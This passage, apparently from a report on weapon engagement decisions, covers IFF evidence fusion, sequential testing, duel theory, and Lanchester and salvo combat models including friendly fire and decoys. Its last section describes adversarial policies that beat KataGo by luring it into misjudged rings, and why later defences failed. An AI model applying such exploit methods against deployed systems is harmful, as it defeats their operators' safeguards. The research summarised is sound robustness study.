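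Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, developed the same approach for the Pentagon's air and missile defence office. His made-up example combines four sources: an IFF query, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, a visual check and a shared data network. The set of results that points most strongly to an enemy is 270 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. The penalties he assumes for errors require odds of nine to one before the crew label anything "hostile".

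If nine aircraft in ten are friendly, those results make the odds 30 to 1 that the aircraft is an enemy, which is enough to use the label. If 99 in 100 are friendly, the odds are less than three to one, and the rule with the lowest expected loss is never to use the label. Ralston thought this could happen after several days of a successful air campaign. The 1991 ban on Patriot crews firing at aircraft was the same rule in practice. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy, the aircraft would have a 6 per cent chance of being hostile even if all four sources indicated that it was.

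Because of this caution, the rule that minimises expected loss labels only 13 per cent of real enemies "hostile", even when nine in ten contacts are friends. In general, only that label leads directly to a shot. Better evidence, unlike a lower threshold, can reduce both kinds of error. When Ralston added three mediocre but independent sources, the share of friends mislabelled fell from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, while the system still caught half the enemies.

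### How many looks to take

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop collecting evidence. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the question to the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then doing wartime research for the US government at Columbia University. The Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. Wald's solution was to let the results determine when to stop firing instead of fixing the number of firings in advance.

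In Wald's sequential test, each observation has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that result is under one hypothesis than under the other. The tester multiplies the ratios as observations come in and stops when the product rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, according to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*. A later version, which *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) credits to Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, adds base rates and costs, which extends the firing threshold to a crew who can keep looking.

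Suppose each look indicates either "enemy" or "friend" and is right ten times as often as it is wrong. The crew let the object go once "friend" results lead by two, and fire once "enemy" results lead by a chosen number. Under all three rules in the table, the crew fire on 99 per cent of enemies.

| Lead needed to fire | Friends fired at | Shots that hit an enemy, with 4,000 friends per enemy | Average looks at a real enemy |
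|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 71% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 6.0 |

Each extra 1.2 looks cuts false engagements tenfold. If a look takes two seconds, the best rule takes about five seconds longer than the worst. A crew with 45 seconds to decide about an Exocet can easily wait that long, but a crew facing a supersonic missile may have only six seconds to decide, which is too few. The test also takes little time on harmless objects, dismissing a typical friend after about 2.4 looks. A crew that always took the same number of looks would need nine to match the middle row.

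Wald's test has no deadline. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) reports that in several settings, including decisions with a deadline, the best strategy is to demand less evidence as time passes. Most of its subjects did demand less over time, though not in the optimal way. If the deadline is random, the best threshold for evidence may not fall steadily. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) could not rule out that the threshold sometimes rises or even jumps.

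A deadline can justify firing on less evidence than the crew would like, but the threshold for firing should never fall below C / (C + M), where C is the harm from a false engagement and M is the harm from a missed one. Below that point, holding fire does less expected harm than firing, even in the last second. So a deadline can't justify firing at something that is probably a friend unless a missed engagement would do more harm than a false one.

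A weapon already in flight can sometimes gather evidence without losing time. *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (Siahkali, Hou and Gupta, 2026) describes a planner for a drone that must reach one of several candidate targets without knowing which is correct. The planner keeps the routes to all the candidates identical for as long as fuel allows, and bends the shared part towards places where the sensors work better. In simulations, it identified the target better than a planner that only delayed the choice. The paper's example is a search for a survivor, although the US Army Research Office paid for part of the work. *Multi-Agent Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization with Anytime-Valid Target Retention for Moving Candidates* (2026) extends the problem to several vehicles that must intercept moving candidates by a fixed deadline.

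### When a second look adds little

All these gains depend on the looks making independent errors. If the look that flags 90 per cent of enemies and 9 per cent of friends shares a fault with the first look, it might flag 80 per cent of the friends that the first one mislabelled. It would then agree with the first look's "enemy" label for 90 per cent of enemies and 80 per cent of friends, so its agreement would raise the probability that the target is an enemy from 71 per cent to only 74, instead of 96. The two Patriot batteries that agreed about Lieutenant White's jet may have shared a fault in this way.

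Fast repetition makes the problem worse. If software queries a failed transponder four times and treats each silence as independent ten-to-one evidence, it multiplies them to get odds of 10,000 to 1 and gives near certainty to a wrong conclusion within seconds. Ralston left correlation out of his examples to keep them simple and listed it as a topic for later research.

AI models also make many of the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15 per cent, instead of the 67 per cent it would if their errors were independent.

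*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. More accurate models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike. Neither study involved weapons, but both are a reason to measure whether models fail together before letting them vote on a target.

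### The noisy duel

So far the enemy's shot has appeared only as part of the risk of waiting. Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began to study both sides' shots together in the late 1940s. AYE Conference's *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels* quotes Blackwell, one of these mathematicians, on how the work began. Two people with one bullet each walk towards each other, and anyone who misses has to keep walking. The group took about a day to work out when they should shoot.

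*Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019), a Delft bachelor's thesis, explains the solution. Time t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at point-blank range. Alice's chance of hitting is p(t) and Bob's is q(t), and both rise from 0 to 1. In a "noisy" duel, each notices if the other fires and misses. If Alice fires at time t, she wins with probability p(t), because if she misses, Bob will wait until he is certain to hit her. If Bob fires at time t instead, she wins if he misses, which has probability 1 − q(t).

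Early on, Alice would rather Bob fired. Later she would rather fire herself. The best moment to fire is when the two chances are equal, which is when

p(t) + q(t) = 1

If Alice and Bob both have accuracy t, they should fire at t = 1/2. If Alice's accuracy is t and Bob's is t², they should fire when t + t² = 1, which gives t = (√5 − 1) / 2, or about 0.62. At that point, Alice's shot would hit with probability of about 0.62 and Bob's with probability of about 0.38.

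If Alice fires when her chance of hitting is 0.5, she wins only half the time. If she plans to wait until it is 0.7, Bob can fire just before that and hit with probability 0.49. Bob's poor aim at a distance lets her wait longer than she could against an equally accurate opponent. Bob should fire when she does, even though he will probably miss, because waiting longer would improve her shot more than it would help him.

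At 0.62, Alice has a 62 per cent chance of winning whether she or Bob fires first, so a faster trigger doesn't help her then. But she is worse off if her gun is too slow to fire on time. If it won't work until 0.7, Bob will fire just before then, and her chance drops to 51 per cent. Bob's poor aim hurts him about as much, since he would win half the time if his accuracy were t but wins only 38 per cent of the time with t squared.

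### The silent duel

Blackwell then considered duellists with silent guns, where neither knows whether the other has already fired and missed. Firing at exactly 1/2 is now a mistake, even when they are evenly matched, so each has to make the timing of the shot unpredictable. If Alice fires at 1/2 and Bob expects it, he can fire just before her and win half the time, while she wins only a quarter of the time and both miss in the remaining quarter.

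When both duellists in the silent duel have accuracy t at time t, the best strategy is to fire at a random time between 1/3 and 1, with probability density 1 / (4t³). The chance of having fired by time t is then (9 − 1/t²) / 8, which is 5/8 at t = 1/2. Most shots therefore come earlier than in the noisy duel, but some come later, and the average accuracy of a shot is still one half. The chance that both duellists miss is one quarter, whereas in the noisy duel a duellist who hears the other miss can wait until a hit is certain.

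With accuracies of t and t squared, firing begins at about 0.48 instead of 0.62. Alice fires before 0.62 about 59 per cent of the time. Bob randomises too, but about 7 per cent of the time he waits until the end to fire, hoping Alice has already missed.

Competitors fire earlier when there are more of them. Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, give each marksman a separate target and award the prize for the most distant hit, or divide it equally if everyone misses. The earliest shots have a one-in-three chance of hitting with two marksmen and a one-in-seven chance with six. Overall, each of the six misses about 70 per cent of the time. Alpern and Howard suggest the model could also apply to research contests.

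Marksmen wait longer to fire when the consequences of failure are worse. If two marksmen get nothing when both miss, neither fires until the chance of a hit is at least 41 per cent.

### What the models leave out

The duellists know whom they are shooting at, so a false engagement is impossible and a bad shot wastes only a bullet. The firing threshold accounts for false engagements, but someone has to decide how bad each outcome would be. Ralston lists what a commander would have to weigh, including the enemy's likely payload and the political damage of killing friends, and doubts that anyone can do this without subjective judgement.

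A battery crew may die if they miss a real missile, while a false engagement kills somebody else. Even a conscientious crew may therefore give M a higher value than their commander would, which is a reason to set the threshold in advance rather than leave it to the people under attack.

Real forces also have many shots. In *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions* (2007), once one side runs out of ammunition, the other waits until it is certain to hit, so each shot a side wastes brings it closer to a certain hit from its opponent. Real opponents may also start on unequal terms. In *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty*, one side sees the other first but never learns when it has been seen itself. That is closer to Vietnam, where the crews who were shot down had rarely seen their attackers.

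The hardest thing to model is an enemy who shapes the evidence. Blackwell also worked on this problem, with Bellman and Lasalle. Their 1949 paper, *Application of Theory of Games to Identification of Friend and Foe*, treats identification as a game rather than a measurement.

The look described earlier flags 90 per cent of enemies and 9 per cent of friends, so a "friend" result normally cuts the odds of an enemy by a factor of nine. If the enemy learns to imitate friends and the look misses half of the enemy aircraft it would have flagged, it will flag only 45 per cent of them, and a "friend" result will cut the odds by less than a factor of two. The crew will miss more enemies, and a friendly pilot who gives the right answer will have much less protection.

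## Lanchester and salvo models of firing first against firing accurately

A duel with one bullet each ends after one or two shots, but forces with many weapons keep firing as both sides take losses. Lanchester's equations model such battles as a steady stream of fire, which suits guns, while Hughes's model them as a few large salvos, which suits missiles.

### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published his equations in 1916 with the air combat of the First World War in mind. Let A and B be the number of units on each side. Each of A's units destroys a enemy units per minute, and each of B's destroys b, so

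dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dB = bB / (aA), or aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant

If aA² is larger than bB² at the start, it stays larger, so only B can reach zero and A wins. If the two are equal, the sides destroy each other.

The factor a is the rate of fire multiplied by accuracy, which is the chance that a shot destroys an enemy. Two shots a minute at 50 per cent and four shots a minute at 25 per cent both give a = 1. A force that doubles its rate of fire and halves its accuracy therefore destroys enemies no faster, but uses ammunition twice as fast.

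Numbers matter more than rate of fire or accuracy, because Lanchester's square law squares them. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which one side has twice as many units but the other side's units are three times as effective. The larger side wins, because 2² is more than 3. But if the smaller side can fight its enemy's two halves one after the other, it wins with nearly 60 per cent of its own units left. A fast force might manage this by attacking before the enemy has assembled, so tempo can win a battle that a higher rate of fire would not.

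### Adding friendly fire

MacKay notes that friendly fire needs only one more term. If each of A's units also destroys f of its own side's units per minute, then

dA/dt = −bB − fA

The sides are evenly matched when both lose the same fraction of their strength each minute, because then the ratio between them never changes. A's fraction is (bB + fA) / A and B's is aA / B. Setting these equal and multiplying by AB shows that A wins only if

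aA² > bB² + fAB

If each side has 100 units, with a = b = 1 and f = 0.1, A's side destroys one of its own units for every ten enemy units. The two sides would annihilate each other without friendly fire, but with it A's side loses all its units while about 29 enemy units survive. A's own fire causes only about seven of its 100 losses, a smaller share than in any of the surveys of real wars described earlier.

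Seven losses matter so much because the sides started equal, and every lost unit also stops shooting. With 106 units instead of 100, A would have won despite hitting some of its own. The United States could withstand a much higher share of friendly fire in 1991 because it was far stronger than Iraq.

Friendly fire also makes it harmful to trade accuracy for speed at a rate that would otherwise make no difference. Suppose A doubles its rate of fire and halves its accuracy against the enemy, while each shot remains just as likely to hit a friend. Then a is still 1, but f doubles to 0.2, and about 38 enemies survive instead of 29.

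A head start can make up for friendly fire, though. If A destroys six enemies before the rest reply, it wins even with f = 0.1. A force that kills some of its own people can still be right to hurry if that lets it fire a few shots before the enemy can reply.

### The time it takes to tell targets apart

These equations assume that every shot is aimed at a known enemy. *Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys* (Gaver and Jacobs, 1997) adds unarmed civilians or decoys to one side. The other side's soldiers must spend time on each person they come across, whether or not they shoot. In one example, 100 fighters mingle with 50 civilians, whom the soldiers always recognise as civilians, and the first side to fall to 85 per cent of its strength loses. With equal kill rates, and with force sizes tested in steps of ten, it took 130 soldiers to win. If they recognised a fighter only 80 per cent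 of the time, it took 140.

In these equations, careful soldiers can need a larger force than indiscriminate ones. Suppose that 100 fighters hide among 100 civilians, and the battle continues until one side has nobody left. Soldiers who shoot everyone they see need a force of about 141 to draw. Soldiers who never shoot a civilian need about 173, because they spend as long on each civilian as they would on a shot, and the civilians remain to distract them.

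This result depends on how long it takes to recognise a civilian. Gaver and Jacobs mention a colleague's version that leaves out this time, and there a perfectly discriminating force needs only 100 soldiers. If dismissing a civilian takes a fraction c of the time a shot takes, the force needed is 100 × √(1 + 2c). Discriminating is better than shooting at everything when c is less than one half. Software that quickly rules out false targets could therefore help a force fight faster as well as more accurately.

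The comparison is fair, within limits, for decoys, but it is monstrous for civilians because it gives their deaths no weight. According to the paper, killing civilians can also inflame resistance until the population becomes an active threat.

Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, reviews models in which an army fights guerrillas who can see it better than it can see them. If the army knows where none of them are, it must double its kill rate to match the strength it would have with perfect information. If it can locate 10 per cent of them, its kill rate must rise by about 65 per cent, and if it can locate 50 per cent, by less than 25 per cent. Kress concludes that a small percentage rise in kill rate generally helps more than the same rise in information. This favours firepower over finding targets, although the kill rate already includes how accurately soldiers fire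 at targets they have found.

In a second model from the same review, misdirected fire helps the enemy. The army's stray shots kill civilians, and some of the survivors join the guerrillas. Suppose guerrillas make up 1 per cent of the population and the army has half the information it needs. Then about half its fire hits guerrillas and half hits civilians. If each civilian casualty produces more than about one recruit, the army creates guerrillas faster than it kills them, and doubling its rate of fire makes their numbers grow faster. Nobody knows the true recruitment rate, which must vary from war to war.

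### Hughes's salvo model

Naval officers had studied gun battles with similar equations before Lanchester. In 1905 Commander Bradley Fiske of the US Navy assumed that each salvo reduced the other fleet's strength by about a tenth of the firing fleet's remaining strength. On that assumption, if two fleets start equal, the one that fires first leads by only 100 to 90 after its opening salvo, and wasting a salvo is also a modest setback.

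Missiles and aircraft made a single salvo far more destructive. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, developed a model for this kind of battle, describing it in detail in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992) and in a journal article, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). In words, it is

ships lost = (accurate missiles arriving − missiles stopped) / hits needed to disable a ship

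The result must be between zero and the number of ships present. Hughes counts ships that can no longer fight, whether or not they sink. A damaged ship loses firepower and defences in proportion to the hits it takes.

He illustrates the value of striking first with the aircraft carriers of 1942, when one carrier's aircraft could disable about one enemy carrier. Suppose three carriers face two. If the three attack first, they disable both enemies and lose none of their own. If the two attack first, only one of the three is left to fight back. Under Lanchester's equations, the larger side would lose less than one carrier.

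Hughes concludes that a fleet wins handsomely only by attacking "effectively first", so striking first is not enough if the attack is ineffective. He attributes the advantage mainly to scouting. The admiral who struck first was usually the one who had found the other fleet, and deciding quickly did little to help an admiral who did not know where the enemy was.

### Three ships against three

Suppose each side has three ships. Each ship fires four missiles and can stop two, and two hits disable it. If both fleets fire accurately at the same moment, each faces 12 missiles. Each fleet stops six, and the other six disable all three of its ships.

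Now suppose one side fires first, but less accurately because it hurried, and the enemy's surviving ships reply with perfect accuracy. The last column compares this with waiting to aim. The comparison assumes that a side that waits wins outright with an accurate salvo, unless the enemy fires an accurate one first, in which case the waiting side loses all its ships. The score for each outcome is the number of ships the side has left minus the number the enemy has left.

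| Accuracy of first salvo | Accurate missiles | Hits | Enemy ships left | Missiles in the reply | Own ships left | Waiting is better if the enemy's chance of firing first is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Never better |
| 75% | 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 25% |
| 67% | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 58% | 7 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| 50% | 6 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 100% |

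At full accuracy, the first salvo wipes out the enemy. At 75 per cent, half the enemy fleet survives, but it can fire only six missiles, and the side that fired first stops them all. At 50 per cent, the first salvo has no effect, and the enemy's reply destroys the side that fired first.

The outcome changes so sharply because the defenders stop a fixed number of missiles rather than a fixed share. The first six accurate missiles have no effect. Each one after that disables half a ship, which removes two missiles from the reply and saves one of the attacker's ships, until the reply is too small to get through. The attacker therefore loses no ships at 100 or 75 per cent accuracy, but all three at 50 per cent.

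A fleet could make up for poor accuracy by firing more missiles, just as a higher rate of fire can replace accuracy in Lanchester's equations. If each ship fired eight missiles with 50 per cent accuracy, 12 accurate missiles would arrive, as in the top row. Firing earlier would not make up for poor accuracy, because the same share of missiles would miss.

The argument for haste is strongest in the last column, where the enemy is certain to fire an accurate salvo within the next minute. Firing a poor salvo now is then at least as good as waiting, though at 50 per cent accuracy the side loses everything either way. Rushing is a mistake only when there was some chance of firing a better salvo later, so commanders need to judge how close the enemy is to firing as well as how good their own aim is.

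Hughes preferred to make ships tougher. If each ship took four hits to disable instead of two, an accurate first salvo would disable only half the enemy fleet, and if the first salvo were wasted, the enemy's reply would disable only half the attacker's fleet. Tougher ships therefore reduce both the reward for firing first and the penalty for missing. Hughes also found that having more ships was the most consistent advantage. To match a fleet twice its size, a smaller fleet needs ships that each have twice the firepower, twice the defences and twice the toughness.

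### Decoys and surprise

The model gives the defenders an unrealistic advantage by assuming they never waste an interceptor on a missile that would have missed anyway. Without this assumption, the bottom row of the table changes. Six interceptions spread at random over 12 missiles, six of them accurate, would stop only three of the accurate ones on average, because the inaccurate missiles would act as decoys. The other three accurate missiles would disable half the defending fleet, and the attacker could then stop every missile fired in reply.

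Real decoys, like the ones Russia mixes with its armed drones, have the same effect for less money. If six accurate missiles arrive among six decoys, defenders with six shots stop three missiles on average, instead of the six they would stop if they could tell missiles from decoys. If identifying the missiles slows the defenders to four shots, all of which stop real missiles, two missiles hit instead of three. Identifying the missiles is worthwhile here until it halves the number of shots the defenders can take, the same break-even point as with the hidden fighters.

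Defenders can also use decoys, whose effect depends heavily on timing. Hughes distinguishes chaff that distracts missiles before the interceptors reach them from chaff that draws off the ones that get past. Suppose 12 accurate missiles are incoming, the interceptors can stop six, and chaff diverts half the missiles it faces. If the chaff is used before interception, it diverts six missiles and the interceptors stop the rest. If it is used afterward, it diverts only three of the six that got past the interceptors, and the other three hit.

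He adds multipliers between zero and one for scouting, training and the defenders' alertness, which matters most to the argument about speed. If the defenders are as unready as the crews of the Sheffield and the Hanit, their alertness is close to zero and they stop nothing. A salvo with 50 per cent accuracy then scores six hits and destroys the whole fleet. Firing quickly can therefore make up for inaccuracy if it catches the enemy unprepared, but not if the enemy's defences are already on.

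### Chance

The results so far have been averages. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) adds chance by randomly varying the number of accurate missiles, the number of interceptions and the damage per hit. With six ships on each side, of the same kind as in the example above, a simultaneous exchange in the original model destroys both fleets completely. With chance added, the standard deviation of the result was about 2.2 ships, which implies that part of a fleet survives nearly half the time.

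Chance also makes the threshold less sharp. Suppose each of the 12 missiles in the first salvo independently has a 50 per cent chance of being accurate, and the defenders always stop six. At least one missile gets through 39 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent accuracy, the "safe" row of the table, there is still about a 35 per cent chance that the enemy keeps enough ships for part of its reply to get through. To be safe, an attacker therefore needs considerably more accuracy than the averages suggest.

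Missiles that run the same software may not fail independently. In the extreme case, either all 12 are accurate or none are. The average is still six, but the first salvo has an even chance of destroying the enemy fleet and otherwise does nothing. Armstrong later tested his model against simulations of 486 scenarios and found that it generally performed very well but was less accurate when the missiles' results were positively correlated.

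He advises a stronger fleet to look for predictable conditions, where its advantage will count, and a weaker one to look for uncertainty and hope for luck. A weapon with erratic results may therefore suit the weaker side, provided that its average performance is no worse, while the side with more ships has the most to lose from using it.

Armstrong's *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* is another extension, covering fleets that know only roughly where their targets are. A commander who fires before the scouts have finished is often in this position.

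### Do the models fit real battles?

Lanchester's square law has a poor record on land. MacKay reports that it does not fit the daily losses at Kursk in 1943 or in the Ardennes in 1944 well, and that researchers who let the exponents vary have found very different best-fitting values for different battles. One analysis of many battles implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of 0.7 rather than 2. If so, doubling a force's numbers would increase its strength by only about 60 per cent, while doubling its effectiveness would still double it. The figure of 29 survivors in the friendly-fire example depends on the square law, so it illustrates how errors can build up rather than predicting how many people would survive.

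The Dupuy Institute, which studies data from past battles, also finds little support for the square law. Among failed attempts to find such a pattern, it cites Fain's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (1977), an analysis of 60 land engagements from the Second World War. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the gap between simulated and real battles to chance. Hughes explains it more specifically, saying that defenders on land shelter behind terrain and that much of the fire in a land battle suppresses the enemy without killing anyone. He thinks that neither matters much at sea.

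The naval evidence Hughes cites is better. Thomas Beall, a US Navy lieutenant, tested simple models of gunfire and salvos on 14 battles from the two world wars and called them "a fair representation of reality". But he gave the models facts from each battle: which ships fought, when they opened fire, whether they were surprised and how often they hit. Hughes writes that no model of any complexity could have reproduced the battles without those facts, and that a model's power to predict without them is "nil". This seriously limits the models' use in choosing between a fast weapon and an accurate one, because nobody knows a weapon's accuracy in combat beforehand. In Vietnam, for example, the Sparrow missile's crews had expected far better results than they got.

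None of the 14 battles involved guided missiles. Another officer, Jeffrey Cares, compared the salvo model with 275 battles in a Navy wargame, which is itself a model. Ships fired 1,900 missiles in those battles. The wargame's results differed from the salvo model's mainly because multiple ships fired at the same target and because hits were spread unevenly.

The 1973 battle off Baltim is an example of the table's bottom row. The Egyptian boats fired first, missed with every missile, and lost. One small battle cannot validate the equation.

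Armstrong (2014), in *The salvo combat model with a sequential exchange of fire*, estimated that attacking first would have helped the Americans more than an extra carrier at the Coral Sea in May 1942, the first battle between aircraft carriers. This is a large effect in favour of speed. However, Armstrong and Powell, in *A Stochastic Salvo Model Analysis of the Battle of the Coral Sea*, found that the same forces could have produced a wide range of results, so the actual outcome is weak evidence for or against the model.

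### Effects that the equations do not count

Fire that misses can still affect a battle. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the German commander ordered a torpedo attack on the British battleships. Every torpedo missed, but the British commander turned his ships away to avoid them, and the German fleet escaped. Hughes cites this as a case where his model fails, because it would give the attack a value of zero. The example also favours quick, inaccurate fire, which may disrupt an enemy's aim or force him to move. This is unlikely to work against an enemy who can tell that the missiles will miss.

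The salvo equations also leave out politics. In Hughes's model, the United States would have lost only the missiles it fired when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The extended Lanchester models count friendly fire and misidentification as lost units or lost time, and only the guerrilla model includes any benefit to the enemy from civilian deaths. None of the equations accounts for an ally withdrawing from a coalition or a commander switching the weapon off after its first mistake.

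## Experiments in which strong AI was beaten by exploiting its weaknesses

In the salvo equations, a weapon's accuracy is a fixed number, but an enemy who studies the weapon may find a situation in which it nearly always fails. The clearest experiments on this come from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

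KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines. At 4,096 visits a move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

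In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program that won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at that setting. Yet their program plays Go badly. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to exploit one opponent's weaknesses, and it need not be good in general. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) had already trained such policies against simulated humanoid robots. In two of its games, the attacker never stood up and won by positioning its body so that the sight of it made the other robot act badly. Those robots were not very skilled, and KataGo was a much harder test of whether greater skill might protect against such attacks.

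### How the attacker learned

Wang and colleagues could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use the numbers inside the network. Their attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, to avoid imitating its opponent. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker began by playing at random and would have lost every game to the full program, so its first opponent was an early, weaker version. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later gave KataGo more visits.

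Training the first attacker took only 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a more serious weakness. Its training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre chip, or about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

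### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, which decides the game. A human player would see the danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. An operator who relied on that estimate would have had almost no warning.

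Giving KataGo more time helped surprisingly little. The attacker won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits a move, and 72 per cent of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. At ten million visits, KataGo was examining some 2,400 times as many positions as in the games where the attacker won 97 per cent of the time. A slower machine is therefore not automatically more reliable. Each extra visit consults the same network, so it can repeat the same errors.

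Without further training, the attacking program also used the trick to win 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he then won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against KataGo and four more programs.

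KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Years of ordinary use had not revealed a fault that let opponents who looked for it beat the program in nearly every game.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 chip-days, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

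Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more intensive defences would hold. They first tested later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of Wu's special practice. The second defence was nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. About 18 per cent of KataGo's practice games in these rounds were against the attacker.

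The third defence was to use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and Wu had suggested that such a network might evaluate groups by local features and fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

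Before any of these defences, the original attacker had won 97 per cent of its games.

| Defence | Original attacker's win rate | Newly trained attackers' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on constructed positions | 0% | 92%, or 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90%, or 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The new attacker that won 92 per cent of its games used 8 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defence, and the one that won 90 per cent used 26 per cent. Most of the new attackers still relied on some form of ring. One used a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. This attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

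Adding each new attack to the training did not end the problem either. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI, a new ring attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 27 per cent at 65,536. Wu added positions from that attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. A later attacker scored the 56 per cent in the table against the May 2024 version.

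In a comment on the LessWrong post of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained why the fault persists. Rings vary in size, in the stones inside them, in how securely they are connected and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it learns little about them, and what it learns from ordinary groups does not carry over well enough. He thinks any one attacker probably finds one or two of the resulting flaws and stops looking. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against.

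The defences did help. Defending against an attack that stays the same takes little computing, and in the nine-round experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. The defences also made extra search more useful. One attacker, trained with under 5 per cent of the defended program's computing, won 81 per cent of games when that program used 512 visits but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. So extra time can help once a system has learned something about its weakness, although another attacker still won 42 per cent of games against the same program at 65,536 visits.

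Tseng and colleagues suggest that training a program against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it, as might letting it keep adapting while an opponent probes it.

### Later experiments with robots and networks

Work since 2024 has extended the search for weaknesses beyond board games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations that an AI agent handles badly. It does not require training an attacker or depend on how the agent is built. This should make faults easier to find for an enemy and for a manufacturer who wants to fix them before selling the system.

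*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) ran repeated rounds of attack and defence on the software controlling a humanoid robot. The robot reached its goal in all 16 runs without an attack. Under attack, it reached the goal in 10 of 40 runs without defences (25%) and 25 of 120 runs with them (21%).

In 90 of those 120 runs, the robot faced attacks that had succeeded when it was undefended, and the defences saved it in 11. In the other 30, it faced attacks that had failed when it was undefended, yet it still missed its goal in 16. The defences rejected suspicious sensor readings, and may also have rejected some that the robot needed. They had done no harm when nobody was attacking, so a test without an attacker would have missed this problem.

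*The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports a milder result from simulated attacks on computer networks. All its automated defenders did significantly worse against a trained attacker they had not faced before. The attacker may simply have used one route into the network more often than earlier opponents did, so this is better evidence of brittleness than of deliberate exploitation.

### Simulated air combat

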